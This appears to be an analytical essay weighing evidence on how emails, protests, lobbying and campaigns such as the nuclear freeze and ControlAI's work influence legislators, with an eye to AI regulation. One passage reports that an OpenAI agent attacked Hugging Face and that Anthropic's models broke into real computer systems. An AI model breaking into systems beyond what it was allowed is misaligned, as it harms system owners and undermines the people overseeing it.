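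Bergan (2015) warns in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that few people were paying attention to the bill and that the parties had no clear positions on it. He expects constituent contacts to have smaller effects on publicised and polarising subjects. A clause about who may evaluate AI models fits the conditions he studied much better than a ban on superintelligence.

The two results can be turned into a price for each vote:

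*messages per extra vote = messages to each legislator / rise in the chance of support*

One extra vote took 15 emails in New Hampshire (3 / 0.20). In Michigan it took about 180 calls among the legislators who got 22 each, and about 540 among those who got 65 each. But an extra vote changes the law only if the result is close, and the Michigan bill passed by a wide margin.

*Writing Your Representatives* uses past votes in Congress to estimate how often a small shift would have reversed a result. Its model suggests it takes about 17,000 messages to change one outcome in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, though the plausible range for Congress runs from 810,000 to 17 million. Assuming the same cost per message, its estimate for California implies about 120,000 messages. The campaigners who plan to make 23,552 calls to California's legislators about superintelligence would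 then have roughly a one in five chance of changing the outcome of one vote. That would be an excellent result for volunteers, but the estimate depends on two small experiments with bills on smoking and bullying, neither of which threatened an industry worth trillions of dollars.

### Experiments that found no effect

Later experiments have been less encouraging, but most did not test pressure from voters. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In one, a disabled veteran explained particular bills face to face to 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. They were no more likely to put their names to those bills than legislators he had not briefed. When a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other legislators, support rose by about four points. In the other three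 experiments, lobbyists sent legislators facts about university funding and asked them to tweet their support, with no detectable effect.

Camp and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Yan in which calls from an interest group's staff had no effect, but calls from constituents may have had one. The null results are therefore compatible with Bergan's. A legislator who distrusts a lobbyist's facts may still want to please a voter. In *Who Listens to the Grass Roots?*, Richardson and John (2012) had citizens' groups send letters to 248 English councillors. Adding more information to the letters made no overall difference to the response, though it made councillors more likely to pass the letter to an expert. Every councillor got a letter, so the experiment cannot show whether writing at all was worthwhile.

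Mass emailing may have become less effective since Bergan's first test. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that software has made ten thousand emails about as easy to send as a hundred, so legislators who receive many duplicates have had to find new ways of interpreting them. In New Hampshire, where anyone can now register an opinion on a bill online, Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* found that these submissions seemed to make no difference to most bills, though they might matter for obscure or less partisan ones. By contrast, Jeff Smith, a former Missouri senator, found that in his state contact from constituents seemed to have a substantial effect and campaign donations none. Neither comparison was randomised, and people may write more about bills whose fate is already clear.

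Donations seem to help people get meetings with officials. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political organisation ask 191 congressional offices to meet its local members. Some requests described the members as constituents and others as donors. According to Magee, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for those described as donors.

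A campaign also has to persuade people to write, and the most alarming message may be a poor way to do it. Magee describes an experiment in which Adam Levine and Reuben Kline emailed about 100,000 people on behalf of an environmental group. Adding a paragraph about the threat of climate change to readers' health made them more concerned, but reduced the number who signed a petition by 13%. A paragraph about the threat to their food reduced the number by 15%. In a later experiment, a message about the benefits of acting increased signatures. Writing to supporters about human extinction may therefore make them more concerned but less likely to sign, unless the message also describes the benefits of acting. Personal attention helps much more. When a health campaign asked its members to sign a pledge, 3.7% of those who got a standard email signed, compared with 11% of those whose email repeated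 their own earlier comments.

The best evidence for slow, personal organising comes from local campaigns against teenage drinking. In a trial covering 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings over two and a half years and recruited 2,415 residents. Police and shops changed their practices, and shops became less likely to sell alcohol to young people. In a second trial, in the Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma, the success rate of young-looking buyers trying to buy alcohol fell by 18 percentage points. People worried about AI mostly can't walk into the places they want to change, as these residents could, though opponents of data centres have had a similar advantage in local votes.

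### Rallies, rain and riots

The effect of a protest is harder to measure, because places with large protests usually had sympathetic voters already. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) studies the rallies that the conservative Tea Party movement held across the United States on April 15, 2009. There were more than 500 of them, attended by between 440,000 and 810,000 people, and rain kept some people at home. To get around the problem of existing sympathies, the paper compares rainy places with dry ones that had been equally likely to have rain that day.

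Where the weather was good, the movement later had more activists and raised more money. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. An increase in attendance equal to 0.1% of the population raised the Republican share of the vote in 2010 by 1.9 percentage points. In a district with 700,000 people and 200,000 voters, 700 more protesters would mean about 3,800 more Republican votes, or more than five for each additional protester.

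One afternoon's attendance probably had such a large effect because people met there and went on to organise together. The effect did not fade as politicians learned more about public opinion, as it should have if they had only taken the crowds as a sign of that opinion. This supports PauseAI's emphasis on local groups, since supporters who exchange contact details at a protest may be more useful afterwards than those who only attend.

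This method works only if rain affects votes solely by changing attendance. Mellon reviewed 289 studies that use weather in this way in *Rain, rain, go away* and identified 194 ways in which the assumption might fail. For example, a dry rally may also be more cheerful and attract more cameras, in which case the estimate of five votes per protester is too high. Madestam and colleagues reply that their results would still show that the rallies mattered.

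*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) compared peaceful and violent protests by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. In counties near peaceful protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency. Wasow attributes the difference largely to news coverage. Reporters wrote about civil rights when police attacked peaceful marchers, but about crime and disorder when protesters were violent.

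Campaigners should be cautious about applying this to AI. The political scientist Ryan Enos, whom Blei interviewed about Wasow's work, stresses that the racial politics and the scale of destruction were very different in the 1960s. Police carrying a few demonstrators away from OpenAI's door are also unlikely to shock the public as the beatings in Alabama did. Still, nothing in Wasow's results suggests that violence would help campaigners.

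Most recent protests have achieved less than either of these examples. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* covers 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from guns to immigration. The protests generated a lot of online activity but hardly changed opinions or votes, except for those after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. The Tea Party was therefore unusually successful, and AI protests will probably gain fewer than five votes per protester.

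### The nuclear freeze

The American nuclear freeze movement is the closest historical parallel to a campaign against superintelligence. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to check that the other had stopped. Like today's campaigners, her supporters wanted two rival powers to halt a race together, and large majorities backed the freeze in polls.

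The nuclear freeze movement grew quickly. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York, and that autumn voters in nine states approved the freeze, while Arizona's rejected it. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in 1982, then passed a weaker one in May 1983. The Senate set it aside that October. President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states in 1984. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze.

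The historian Lawrence Wittner nevertheless gives the movement considerable credit in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003). In 1982 Reagan opened talks on reducing long-range weapons and began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war. His adviser Robert McFarlane later recalled that officials had feared the movement would lose them votes in Congress for new missiles. Congress did limit the MX, a large new missile, to 50 instead of the 100 Reagan wanted. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing all their medium-range land-based missiles, including the cruise missiles that CND had opposed in Britain.

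Others give the movement less credit. In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), David Meyer describes how politicians co-opted it by offering milder language and a nonbinding resolution. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) stresses that Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for decades. The treaty also came several years after the movement peaked, and Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 explains its timing much better. The protests probably made Reagan more willing to negotiate and more careful in what he said, because his officials were worried about Congress, but the evidence that the protests produced the treaty is weak.

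AI campaigners face a harder task than the campaigners against Reagan's missiles in one respect. Congress could restrain Reagan by refusing to buy the missiles. Private investors pay for most AI development, so Congress can restrain it only by passing a new law, which is much harder than withholding money.

### ControlAI and the Big Ask

The fullest record of pressure on politicians about AI comes from ControlAI's work in Britain. In June 2026 lgonza and a co-author assessed that work on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on a draft and supplied much of the data. They disclose all this, but their praise for ControlAI and their conclusion that more funding would be an excellent investment still deserve some suspicion.

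Between December 2024 and May 2026, 125 lawmakers publicly signed a statement that calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and treats superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament, and about three staff did most of the work. They held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians they met who were not already supporters then signed. That would account for roughly 78 signatures, so a substantial minority probably signed without a meeting or before one.

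ControlAI's campaign had no comparison group, but the meetings almost certainly caused most of the signatures that followed them. When the campaign began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The veteran in Camp's experiment had no such success. Perhaps this is because he met nearly every legislator assigned to him, while politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are likely to be curious about it already.

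Constituents contributed much less. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent over 10,000 emails, and the assessment attributes about 5 to 10 signatures to them, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Comparison with other campaigns is rough because a vote for a bill differs from a signature.

| Campaign | Messages | Result | Messages per vote or signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, smoking | About 3 emails per legislator | 20 points more support | 15 |
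| Michigan, bullying | 22 to 65 calls per legislator | 12 points more support | 180 to 540 |
| Britain, the Big Ask | Letters from about 200,000 people | 412 signatures | About 490 |
| Britain, ControlAI | Over 10,000 emails | 5 to 10 signatures | 1,000 to 2,000 |

Part of the difference comes from constituency size. A British MP represents about 100,000 people, over 30 times as many as a New Hampshire legislator. If the number of emails needed rises in proportion, 15 emails in New Hampshire would correspond to about 500 in Britain. The AI emails still did two to four times worse than that, which is not surprising, since the subject was unfamiliar and the statement wasn't tied to a particular bill.

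The emails look better when measured by the time they took. Three staff working for 16 months put in about four years of work and won nearly 120 signatures, or about 30 per year of work. If each email took ten minutes, the senders together spent about one working year on 5 to 10 signatures. If they used a prewritten letter that took two minutes, they spent a fifth of a year, or 25 to 50 signatures per year of work. A supporter with two minutes to spare may therefore achieve as much per minute as a professional, although somebody first had to build the mailing list and the tool for sending the emails.

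ControlAI (2026) reports that over 30,000 people have sent more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers in Britain and the United States, an average of about five each. Five messages from one person probably influence a lawmaker less than five from different people, because the lawmaker's office soon recognises the name.

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask is the most successful British campaign in the assessment. It began in May 2005 with the help of the musician Thom Yorke and asked MPs to support a law requiring the government to cut emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs (64%) signed a parliamentary motion. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. It was the world's first national law to set binding climate targets.

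The law came after the letters, but several other things helped it pass. Most MPs already accepted that climate change was a problem, over 100 organisations joined the campaign, and Friends of the Earth had between 120 and 150 staff. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, wanted environmental voters and supported a bill, so Labour risked looking slow. The campaign probably brought the law forward and may have made it stricter. It is a good precedent for letter-writing campaigns for a specific law, particularly when parties are competing to look responsible.

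ControlAI has not reached that stage. Its supporters secured two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI helped to draft the amendment, but the House of Commons had not yet considered it when the assessment appeared. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Britain's new prime minister then gave an AI minister a place at cabinet meetings. Luciana Berger, a former MP who leads the campaign in the Lords, welcomed this, but there is no evidence that the signatures caused it.

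AI companies have far better access to ministers than ControlAI does. The assessment counted 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters over about 15 months, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry. The comparison is slightly unfair because ControlAI chose to focus on ordinary MPs and peers, and because ministers have legitimate reasons to meet companies. But ministers write most British laws, and an MP's signature does not oblige them to act.

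### The letter, the resignation and the companies' pledges

In 2026, some of the strongest pressure on AI companies came from their own staff. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed an open letter calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed its agent's attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic admitted that its models had also broken into real computer systems.

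Both companies paused some training and testing while they investigated. Nolan thinks they did so partly because of the growing concern that had led to the letter. That is plausible, but a company whose model has just broken into someone else's computers has reason to pause even if no staff complain. Anthropic also promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The pledge sets no date or limit, so outsiders would find it hard to tell when Anthropic had broken it. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, so its pause was either short or partial.

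Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in early September, after three years of AI research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they trusted no competitor to be as careful. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

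Other researchers, mostly from OpenAI, had resigned with similar warnings in earlier years. This time, two senior people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. Both were responding to Coxon, so his resignation caused those admissions, which campaigners and politicians can now quote.

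Coxon's warning did not cause the pauses or Anthropic's pledge, because they came first. There is no public evidence that either company has changed its plans because of him. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and a long delay might cost their investors a great deal. His warning may have mattered more to voters. In a late September poll, a majority of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but that poll alone cannot show how many had changed their minds because of him.

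### Election money and the state of the law

The industry has responded to the threat of regulation by spending on elections. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that the two largest AI political groups had raised more than $200 million and spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates by the end of June. Leading the Future, which wants one set of national rules, had spent over $24 million, and Public First Action, which is friendlier to state laws, had spent $20 million. Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million, but restricted the money to educating the public about AI policy.

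Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported, 25 had won their primaries and only one had lost. Nearly all of Public First Action's candidates won too. Groups that want grateful allies in Congress have good reason to support likely winners, so these results mainly show that both groups can pick winners, not that their money works. The race in which they opposed each other is more informative. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had promoted a strict AI safety law, and he lost. A single defeat cannot show that the money decided the race, but other politicians may conclude that it did.

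Bores's law, the RAISE Act, did pass. Before signing it, New York's governor persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to a similar law in California. Leading the Future supported the final version. Compromises like this are common when campaigners and industry both have some power.

Citizens have also helped defend state laws. Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override them and failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. PauseAI's American branch had asked its supporters to oppose the ban, but so had many state governors and attorneys general, who would have been harder for senators to ignore. Stopping a law is usually easier than passing one, because opponents need to win at only one stage.

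No comparable federal law has passed. Members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, soon after the Hugging Face attack and before Coxon resigned. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act gave campaigners a specific bill to write about, but there is no evidence that their letters have won it a majority. By December 4, members of Congress had made three other major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

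Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Congress had passed none of these bills by that date. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.
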